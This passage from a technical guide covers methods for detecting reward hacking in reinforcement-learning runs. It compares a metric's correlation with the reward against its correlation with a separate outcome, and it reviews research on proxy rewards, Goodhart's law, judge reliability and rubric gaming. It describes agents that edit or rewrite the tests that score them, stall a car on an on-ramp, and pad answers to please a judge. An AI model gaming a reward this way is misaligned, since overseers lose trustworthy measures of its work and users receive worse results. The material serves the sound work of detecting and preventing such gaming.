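The product is the drift that comes from the part of the reward that varies with the outcome. The remainder, which is also the numerator of the partial correlation, is the drift that comes from everything else that raises the reward. In the earlier example with 2,000 rollouts, edits to test files had a correlation of 0.45 with the reward, which splits into 0.03 for the product and 0.42 for the remainder. Almost all of the forecast drift would therefore come from things other than the outcome.

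The correlation gap compares the actual training run with an imaginary one that rewards the outcome directly. In the imaginary run, m would drift at a rate of r(m,Y) instead of r(m,R). Edits to test files would drift at 0.05 instead of 0.45, and the number of files read at 0.32 instead of 0.30. A large gap means that the actual reward encourages something that a perfect reward would barely affect, as we would expect if the model were gaming the reward. A poorly measured outcome or a declared penalty can also produce a large gap.

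### Correlation is not transitive

A team whose reward correlates well with the outcome might hope to skip measuring r(m,Y). If m follows R and R follows Y, it seems that m should follow Y. In general this is false. The other two correlations only confine r(m,Y) to the range

r(m,R) r(R,Y) ± √[(1 − r(m,R)²)(1 − r(R,Y)²)].

With r(R,Y) = 0.6 and r(m,R) = 0.45, the range for r(m,Y) is 0.27 ± 0.71, or from about −0.44 to 0.98. The metric could be almost a duplicate of the outcome or a fairly strong sign of failure. We can picture each correlation as the cosine of an angle. The reward is 53° from the outcome and the metric is 63° from the reward, so the metric can be anywhere from 10° to 116° from the outcome. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. When r(R,Y) is 0.6, r(m,R) must be above 0.8, and few unrewarded metrics come close to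 that.

Medical statisticians call a related problem the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate correlates positively with the outcome. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure but damage the heart in another way. In reinforcement learning, optimisation corresponds to the treatment and the reward to the surrogate.

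*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case for learned rewards. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

Under exact reweighting, a very small step cannot produce the paradox, because the derivative of the average outcome equals the outcome's covariance with the reward, which is assumed to be positive. The harm comes from larger steps, as in the worked case, or from changes that reweighting does not describe.

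### A definition of hacking based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking in terms of this pattern. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

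Requiring a correlation excludes rewards such as the exact opposite of the true reward, which would also do harm if optimised but which nobody would call a proxy. The threshold is the true reward that the reference policy earns, because designers who end up below it would have done better to keep that policy. The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches. This fits how people design rewards, since they picture ordinary behaviour and choose a number that tracks success within it.

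A bound links the true reward to the distance from the reference policy. Write ΔR for the gain in average reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and ΔY for the corresponding gain in true reward. Then

ΔY ≥ (1/r) [ΔR − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The distance χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over what the new policy π does, where π₀ is now the reference policy. For tasks with many steps, x is a situation and an action, and π(x) and π₀(x) measure how often each policy encounters that pair. When a language model answers a prompt once, x is the prompt with its answer.

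The proof splits the standardised proxy, as the drift formula does, into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the reference policy. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the proxy can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) more than r times the true reward's gain.

Distance is less dangerous when the correlation is higher, because the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.80 at r = 0.6 to 0.44 at r = 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest gain the bound can guarantee at a given distance also rises with r, even though the 1/r in front is larger for weak proxies. That gain is 0.33√χ² for r = 0.6 and 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9.

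In the worked example, with the starting policy as the reference, r is 0.69. At β = 4, the distance χ² is 1.4. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.37 standard deviations in the outcome, and the actual gain is 0.48. At β = 20, the distance is 8.0. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.60, and the actual loss is 0.54.

The bound does not apply to a policy that does things the reference policy never does. It also does not guarantee that safe improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

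### Five environments and a blocked on-ramp

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward to far below that policy's level. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. The "best restrained" column shows the result for the most successful of several penalties for moving away from the reference policy.

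| Environment | Proxy | Reference policy | Unrestrained | Best restrained | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
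| Tomato watering | also pays for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The results with the penalty somewhat overstate what designers could achieve, because choosing the best penalty required the true reward, which designers seldom have. The chatbot's true reward was itself a larger reward model. An outcome measure stays trustworthy partly because nobody trains on it, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on this one because a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

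The traffic environment simulates a motorway with an on-ramp, where a learned policy controls some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, because traffic moves fast when the road is clear. The optimised policy stopped one of its cars on the on-ramp and never moved it again. Cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, which raised the average speed despite the stationary queue on the ramp. But the commutes of everyone behind the stopped car grew without limit.

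Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation under the reference policy gave no warning. A standing query might have detected the hack once some rollouts included a stopped car and others did not. If the log had recorded the longest time that any car stood still, rollouts with higher values of that metric would have had higher average speeds but worse commutes. Pan and colleagues found that in other cases the reward and the outcome stay highly correlated during hacking, so comparing the two reveals less.

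In the glucose environment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so that every decision looks normal, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the resulting glucose levels improved on the reference policy there, but penalizing differences between individual decisions did not. For the same reason, logging metrics that describe where a rollout ends up is likely to reveal more than logging metrics that describe typical actions.

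### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Knowing only that a proxy has correlation r with the true reward leaves many candidates for the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Fixing the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, they solve for that worst case exactly. In standard deviations, it gives

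ΔY ≥ r ΔR − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − ΔR²).

Unlike the earlier bound, this one counts only the part of the distance that the gain in proxy reward does not explain. For the worked case at β = 20, it gives a loss of 0.54, which equals the actual loss. The two match because, with three kinds of rollout, the correlation leaves only two possible true rewards, and the invented outcome is the worse of them.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same kinds of environment, these policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are not very surprising, since the method optimises for them. The method also needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to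 0.9 for glucose.

They also found that the earlier method could underestimate how far the new policy had moved from the reference policy. The method estimates this distance with a classifier, and when the classifier had too little training, the new policy reached situations that never occurred under the reference policy. The correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward might be in those situations.

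A variant of the method resembles the standing query. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and finds the weights under which the current policy would do worst. The largest weights show where the policy is most vulnerable. Unlike the query, the variant needs no outcome data, but it does need an assumed correlation and a complete list of features. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features missing from training. The query uses outcome data to measure which features go with a high reward and poor work.

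### What happens to things the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a similar warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* without using correlations. In their model, the proxy includes only some of the attributes that people value. More of any attribute is always better, but because resources are limited, increasing one eventually requires reducing another.

If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one did not, the system could still give up a little of it to gain more of something the proxy rewards. Whether this is harmful overall depends on two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually takes total value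 below any chosen level.

Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values of 1 each for those two and 7 each for the others, the total is 16. Moving all four to 5 raises the total to 20. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The early gains are real, so a team that checks only the start of training could be satisfied with the results.

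The result depends on the strong assumptions that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it completely. The theorem also does not establish how soon the damage comes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting optimisation power. They also prove that revising the proxy at suitable intervals can keep total value rising if the system wastes nothing and does not move too fast.

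The theorem is a reason to log things that people value but do not reward, so that the query can include them. Once the system starts sacrificing content diversity to increase engagement, diversity should correlate negatively with the reward while still correlating positively with the outcome. The query reverses the sign of the diversity metric, which then shows a large gap. The theorem applies less to metrics such as edits to test files, which nobody values in themselves and which limited resources do not force to rise.

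### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people rely on it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this happens, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Correlating the reward with outside metrics is more likely to detect some of these than others.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The query can detect this when a logged metric captures part of the difference, such as a judge's preference for long answers. If the difference is random scoring error, no metric will correlate with it, and the query will return no flags even though r(R,Y) is low.

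In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where the correlation held, as with the blocked on-ramp. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The query cannot predict it from ordinary rollouts and can detect it only once unusual ones enter the window. The harm from extreme optimisation depends on how the difference between proxy and goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large differences are common enough, over-optimising the proxy harms the goal rather than merely failing to help it. A few extreme rollouts may therefore matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

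Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Answer length is again an example. At first, length may correlate equally with the reward and the outcome because informative answers are longer, so the query has no gap to detect. As the policy learns to lengthen answers without adding information, length stays correlated with the reward but not with the outcome. The query should therefore detect the gap after a delay, provided the outcome measure does not also favour length.

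Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy, for example by rewriting the tests that score it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this as unlikely in its experiments because the models were not capable enough, and warns that its results might not hold for more capable ones. The query can detect the manipulation if rewriting the tests changes a logged metric and leaves the outcome measure intact. If the agent can also alter the hidden tests, edits to test files will correlate with both scores, and the gap between the two correlations will close.

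## Which flags come from poor outcome data or confounding?

The query uses Y as a measure of real success, but outcome data are noisy, incomplete and often late. Any of these faults can lower r(m,Y) and create a gap between it and r(m,R), even when the policy isn't hacking the reward. Differences between tasks or training stages can also create a gap by raising r(m,R). Most of these problems show up in the log, so a team can check for them before reading any rollouts.

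### Noise in the outcome

Random measurement error weakens a quantity's correlation with everything else, an effect known as attenuation. Its size depends on the measurement's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from the thing measured and not from error. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which the errors are independent of each other and of the true values. Suppose that R and Y both measure the real quality of a rollout, q, with errors of this kind, and that the log records m exactly. Writing rel for reliability,

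r(m,R) = r(m,q) × √rel(R),
r(m,Y) = r(m,q) × √rel(Y).

A harmless metric can be flagged just because the outcome is measured less reliably than the reward. Suppose the metric correlates 0.5 with real quality. The reward comes from a fixed set of tests and has a reliability of 0.9, while the outcome is a single hurried human rating with a reliability of 0.4. The metric's observed correlation is then 0.5 × √0.9 ≈ 0.474 with the reward and 0.5 × √0.4 ≈ 0.316 with the outcome. The gap of about 0.16 is above the minimum for a flag, and with 2,000 rollouts the test statistic Z would be about 8.8. More rollouts would not help, because they only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

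Noise in the metric is less of a problem. It shrinks both correlations by the same factor, so it can hide a gap between them but not create one.

The correction reverses the formula by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. In the example, 0.474/√0.9 and 0.316/√0.4 both equal 0.5, so the gap disappears. When both quantities are noisy, the divisor is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this version to estimate how strongly two of its measures would correlate without noise.

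### Estimating reliability from repeated labels

To estimate the reliability of the outcome, a team can have two raters, or two runs of a judge, score the same rollouts independently. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability of one score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k scores has a reliability of

k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel).

Averaging four ratings would raise the reliability from 0.4 to 0.73 and the metric's observed correlation with the outcome from 0.32 to 0.43. The gap would fall to about 0.05, which is too small for a flag. With a fixed budget, though, more ratings per rollout mean fewer rollouts.

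The reliability estimate should use scores centred within each prompt, because the query does. Suppose 50% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between prompts, 20% from real differences between rollouts of the same prompt, and 30% from error. The reliability is 0.7 over the whole dataset but only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4 within prompts. Correcting with 0.7 instead of 0.4 would leave a false gap of 0.12.

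Repeated scores reveal only the errors that change from one scoring to the next. A judge that scores long answers higher every time has high reliability but a stable bias. If this judge gives the reward, the policy can game the bias, and the correction rightly leaves it in the gap. If the judge measures the outcome instead, the bias goes unnoticed.

Underestimating reliability makes the correction too strong. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this inflated the corrected correlations for short questionnaires. In the query, underestimating the outcome's reliability inflates r(m,Y) and can erase a real gap. With 200 rollouts rated twice, an estimate of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.51, so the corrected r(m,Y) in the example could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.60. Corrected values can even exceed 1, and are then usually rounded down to 1.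 Recomputing the reliabilities in every bootstrap draw includes this uncertainty in the interval for the gap.

The formula also fails when errors are shared. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared errors can strengthen a correlation, or create one where the true value is zero. An overloaded machine, for example, may slow a rollout down and also make its hidden tests time out, which links running time to the outcome. (The correction notice that Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2023), in *Author Correction*, published for the paper does not affect the formulas used here.)

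A quicker check needs no repeated labels. If noise is the only cause of the gap, the two corrected correlations are equal, so r(m,Y)/r(m,R) = √(rel(Y)/rel(R)). Noise also limits r(R,Y) to at most √(rel(R) × rel(Y)). Since no reliability exceeds 1, it follows that

r(m,Y) ≥ r(m,R) × r(R,Y).

If the outcome were noisy enough to break this inequality, it would correlate less with the reward. In the example, r(R,Y) is at most √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The r(m,Y) of 0.316 is above r(m,R) × r(R,Y) = 0.474 × 0.6 = 0.28, so noise could explain the whole gap. In the earlier example with 2,000 rollouts, the product for edits to test files is 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, but the observed r(m,Y) is 0.05. Noise alone cannot explain that gap unless the reward and the outcome share errors that inflate r(R,Y).

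### Task difficulty

A confounder is a third quantity that affects two others and so makes them correlate. In an invented example, task A has easy visible tests and needs changes to several files, while task B has hard visible tests and needs few changes. The hidden tests are equally hard for both.

| Task | Files edited (m) | Visible tests passed (R) | Hidden tests passed (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
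| A | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Over all six rollouts, the number of files edited correlates 0.84 with the reward and 0 with the outcome. Within each task, both correlations are zero, so subtracting each prompt's mean removes the false gap between them.

Differences in prompt difficulty can also hide a real link. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. When they pooled all prompts and checkpoints of a medical run, answers that met more of the criteria seemed to contain as many false claims as others, or fewer. Hard prompts hid the effect of training because they produced both lower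 rubric scores and more errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation between rubric score and the number of false claims was 0.18.

### Training time

Anything that rises steadily during training correlates with anything else that does. Here are six invented answers to one prompt from two stages of a run:

| Training step | Length in hundreds of words (m) | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
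| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the pooled data from both steps, length correlates 0.71 with the reward and −0.38 with the outcome, which is a large gap. Within each step, longer answers score lower on both the reward and the outcome, and the gap is zero. The reward rose by 0.4 between the steps without any improvement in the outcome, so something has gone wrong in this run, but the policy did not raise the reward by writing longer answers. Any other metric that happened to grow between the two steps would also have a gap in the pooled data.

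Such trends are common in published runs and can occur in either direction. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), answers to competition mathematics problems became shorter as accuracy improved, at all three levels of difficulty and with both training algorithms. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters while rubric scores rose. They report a within-prompt correlation of 0.53 between length and scores on the criteria that require something to be present in the answer. They centred by prompt but not by checkpoint, so part of that correlation may reflect length and scores both rising during training.

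Centring by prompt and step removes both kinds of confounding, but not confounding from differences among rollouts in the same group. If some rollouts ran on slower machines or used a different version of the tools, the team should log this so that it can compare rollouts that ran under the same conditions.

### Missing outcomes

Teams often know the outcome only for work that somebody accepted, that was short enough to review, or that the policy finished. These rollouts are not a representative sample of all rollouts, which can bias both correlations.

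Suppose a harmless metric correlates 0.5 with both the reward and the outcome, r(R,Y) is 0.6, and all three quantities are normally distributed. Reviewers accept the best tenth of the rollouts, and the team records outcomes only for those. Among the accepted rollouts, the outcome varies little, so r(m,Y) falls to 0.23. The reward keeps more of its variation, so r(m,R) falls only to 0.34. The gap of 0.11 is just large enough for a flag.

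Selecting rollouts for review by their reward is more likely to hide gaming. If people review only the top tenth by reward, a metric whose correlation with the reward is 0.20 across all rollouts has a correlation of only 0.08 among those reviewed, which is below the query's minimum correlation.

When an unfinished rollout is a failure for the user, the log should record it as one rather than leave the outcome blank. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a run in which every answer from the late stages reached the length limit. If outcomes there had been recorded only for complete answers, the table would have omitted the worst behaviour.

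Discarding prompts on which judges disagree is another form of selection. Mahmoud and colleagues had three judges choose the better of two answers, once with the rubric and once without it. Counting only clear majority decisions kept 432 of 500 prompts, and the judges chose the same winner with and without the rubric on 27.8% of them. Requiring the judges to be unanimous kept only 255 prompts, and agreement fell to 23.1%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the stricter rule raised agreement from 58.5% to 61.1%. Because the direction of the change is hard to predict, the effect is hard to correct for afterwards.

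The best remedy is to choose at random which rollouts get an outcome. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this for human labels, with at least 30 labels per condition. When random choice is impossible, the team can compare r(m,R) in the rows that have an outcome with its value in all rows. In the example of the accepted tenth, the drop from 0.50 to 0.34 would reveal the selection.

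### Late outcomes

Some outcomes, such as whether a customer keeps a piece of code or reports a bug in it, take days or weeks to arrive. The query can run only on rollouts whose outcomes are known. If a training step takes ten minutes and the outcome takes a week, the newest usable rollouts are about 1,000 steps old. Their correlations describe a policy that may have changed since, so they predict the next steps poorly.

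Delay also causes selection bias, because failures often become known before successes. A crash may produce a complaint within an hour, but if success means a month without complaints, it takes a month to confirm. A query that used outcomes as they came in would find mostly failures among its recent rows. The window should therefore include only rollouts older than the full waiting period, even if some newer rollouts already have outcomes. A team can run the query daily with a fast outcome, such as hidden tests, and use the slow outcome to check whether the fast one still measures success.

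### Choosing an outcome measure

No common outcome measure is cheap, precise and independent of the reward all at once.

| Outcome | Cost | Noise | Independence from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | low once written | low, apart from tests that fail at random | partial, if the same people wrote the visible tests |
| Human review | high | high for a single rating | good for rewards based on tests, poor for rewards learned from human ratings |
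| Later user behaviour | low, but slow | high, since users act for many reasons | good, but often known only for accepted work |
| Stronger judge | moderate | depends on the quality being judged | depends on the model family and the rubric |

The outcome metric needs to be independent of the reward, because a bias they share closes the gap between them that would reveal hacking. Human reviewers are a good check on a test-based reward, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators systematically favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, and that preference data slightly favour longer answers. A reward model trained on such ratings picks up the same biases, so length may correlate equally with the reward and with the human outcome. Calibrating a judge against human labels does not remove the problem, because the resulting error rates measure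 agreement with the annotator, not with the correct answer (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

LLM judges vary widely in how well they agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. At the median, judge and expert scores share just under half of their variance, so the reliability of 0.4 in the worked example is plausible. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), seven judges correlated between 0.55 and 0.75 with people on whether a summary was consistent with its source, but only between 0.25 and 0.38 on understandability. All seven understandability correlations are below the minimum for a usable judge in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which sets it at a squared correlation of 0.2, or a correlation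 of about 0.45.

Some of the disagreement between judges and human annotators comes from the annotators. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges matched human scores better on qualities where the annotators agreed with each other, and interpreted this as a sign that the same qualities are hard for both. But noise in the human scores weakens their correlation with any other measure, an effect called attenuation, so the same pattern would appear even with a perfect judge.

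Human labels can correct a judge's scores without replacing them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends always making this correction, even when agreement looks good. Human labels are expensive, but *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number needed to estimate a judge's reliability by 32.5% compared with random selection. The method uses machine-made labels for all items to pick a subset on which the judge's reliability, as estimated from those labels, matches its reliability on the full set.

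Outcome data from a different judge can still be poor if that judge uses the reward's flawed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a trained medical model with its starting model. Three frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. An outcome metric based on the rubric would have missed most of these losses.

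### Rubric Dropout and the two-judge comparison

Yang and colleagues measured hacking with two judges from different model families. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training judge, gpt-4o-mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one, claude-sonnet-4-6, graded the same answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training rollout.

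They take divergence between the two judges' score curves over time as the sign of hacking. They do not interpret the size of the difference between the scores, because one judge may simply be stricter. A judge that always gives ten points too few lowers its whole curve by ten points, but this cannot make its curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. Such a constant offset does not affect the correlation gap either, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation.

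In the medical run with the largest model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The difference between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The same happened at all three sizes, as the stronger judge's scores show:

| Model size | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
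|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so we should expect some decline after the peak. This could explain part of the medical declines of three to five points, but hardly the science declines of 16 to 22 points.

The training judge's errors were also one-sided. Of all the criteria graded at step 600 of the largest medical run, the training judge alone accepted 41.5%, while the stronger judge alone accepted only 2.5%. Random noise would have produced errors in both directions. However, a judge that was always too lenient would also make one-sided errors, so they suggest reward hacking only when combined with the divergence.

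The paper's remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random subset of criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut raises the reward every time. With about half the criteria dropped, the largest model's late average rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for divergence, because most configurations had only one run and repeat runs can differ. For the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, dropout gave 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without it.

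The stronger judge is still not ground truth. If it scores bulleted lists lower than readers would, and the policy uses them increasingly often, its scores will fall even if the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot rule out errors that change with the policy. As further evidence, they cite the late answers, which were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

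Scores from other judges have shown a similar decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with gpt-4o-mini giving the reward, and used a third judge, GPT-4.1, to score it on HealthBench. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When a better judge gave the reward, the score ended at 0.316. They also compared judges with human experts on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The frontier judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and gpt-4o-mini scored about 75. The frontier judges' advantage is modest, and it was measured on answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to exploit a judge.

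### Checks before an investigation

A flag should pass five checks before anyone investigates it. One that fails is unresolved, not cleared, and often needs only better outcome data.

1. The gap remains after centring by prompt and training step, and has the same sign in most steps of the window.
2. Noise cannot explain it. Either r(m,Y) is clearly below r(m,R) × r(R,Y), or the gap is still at least 0.10 after correction for reliability.
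3. The metric's correlation with the reward is about the same in the rows that have an outcome as in all rows.
4. Every rollout in the window is old enough for its outcome to have arrived, and unfinished rollouts count as failures where appropriate.
5. The gap appears again with a second outcome that does not share a judge, a rubric or a test author with the reward. This need not be expensive. If the second outcome correlates 0.6 with the reward, about 100 randomly chosen rollouts are enough to detect a gap of 0.25 four times out of five.

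## How is gaming told apart from what the reward pays for by design?

A metric can pass all five checks and still have nothing to do with gaming, because the reward correlates with each of its own terms and with whatever those terms cause. Suppose designers penalise a coding agent for each token (a word or part of one) it produces. The reward will then tend to rise as running time, commands run and transcript length fall. The outcome measures only whether the program works, so it may not track any of them. Unless a team can recognise such consequences, most of the metrics the query lists will reflect deliberate design choices.

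### Four reasons for a gap

A flagged metric may measure almost the same thing as a declared reward term. For example, when a run penalizes token count, the query skips that metric but includes character count unless somebody notices the overlap.

A correlation between the reward and an outside metric may also be a by-product of a declared reward term. For example, a token penalty shortens running time because generating fewer tokens takes less time, even if nobody cares how long a rollout takes.

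More seriously, the metric may reveal that an agent is scoring well on a declared term in a way the designers did not intend. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents in the video game Riverraid that were rewarded for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, and so earned a high reward without flying. Rewriting the visible tests is another example, since the share of tests passed is a declared term. So is splitting functions to game a complexity measure, which happened at Cursor, a maker of coding tools.

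The reward may favour a feature that none of its terms was meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who selected it, and the reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The designers wanted playful language but had not decided to reward mentions of creatures.

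### A register of terms

The simplest way to sort flags is a register, a table that lists every term in the reward with its purpose and the metrics that should depend on it. For a coding agent with a token penalty, it might look like this:

| Term | Purpose | Should move with it | Should not move with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests passed (more is better) | stands in for working software | hidden tests passed | edits to test files, special cases for particular inputs |
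| Tokens (fewer is better) | lower running costs | running time, transcript length | hidden tests passed, checks run before finishing |

If the query flags running time, the team can test the innocent explanation listed in the register, but the register lists none for edits to test files. The team should write the register before training starts, because after a metric is flagged it is easy to think of a reason why it was bound to move.

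A register contains only the dependencies that somebody foresaw, and it can also be wrong about the terms themselves. Pan and colleagues use traffic to illustrate three ways this can happen. The designers may choose bad weights, for instance by penalising acceleration too little when they want lower emissions. They may measure a concept by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or they may measure the right quantity in too few places, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards, and the true reward fell under five of them as the policies became more capable: one of the four with bad weights, three of the four with the wrong quantity, and the only one with too narrow a scope. This small, hand-made sample suggests that the purpose column deserves at least as much care as the weights.

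### Testing each component

Many rewards are weighted sums, R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where each c is one term. Covariance then splits in the same way:

Cov(m, R) = w₁ Cov(m, c₁) + w₂ Cov(m, c₂) + …

Dividing each part by the product of the standard deviations of m and R gives its contribution to r(m,R). Because a metric's covariance with the reward predicts how the metric will drift, these contributions also show which reward term is moving the metric.

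Return to the coding agent from the example with 2,000 rollouts, and suppose now that its reward included a token penalty, with all the correlations unchanged. Running time correlates 0.90 with tokens, edits to test files correlate 0.05 with tokens, and tokens correlate −0.39 with the reward. If the penalty accounts for 15% of the reward's variance, and the visible-test score is unrelated to token count, the correlations split as follows:

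| Metric | From visible tests | From the token penalty | r(m,R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to test files | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Running time | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The token penalty explains all of the link with running time and none of the link with edits.

OpenAI found the source of the goblins with a comparison of this kind. Usage data had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them. The researchers then compared how each reward signal scored reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against other outputs for the same task. The signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing outputs for the same task serves the same purpose as centring by prompt.

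The case also shows a weakness of the method. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. A component test restricted to rollouts without the prompt would have found no reward for these mentions, because the Nerdy reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to generalisation, reinforced when model outputs containing the words became training data for later models.

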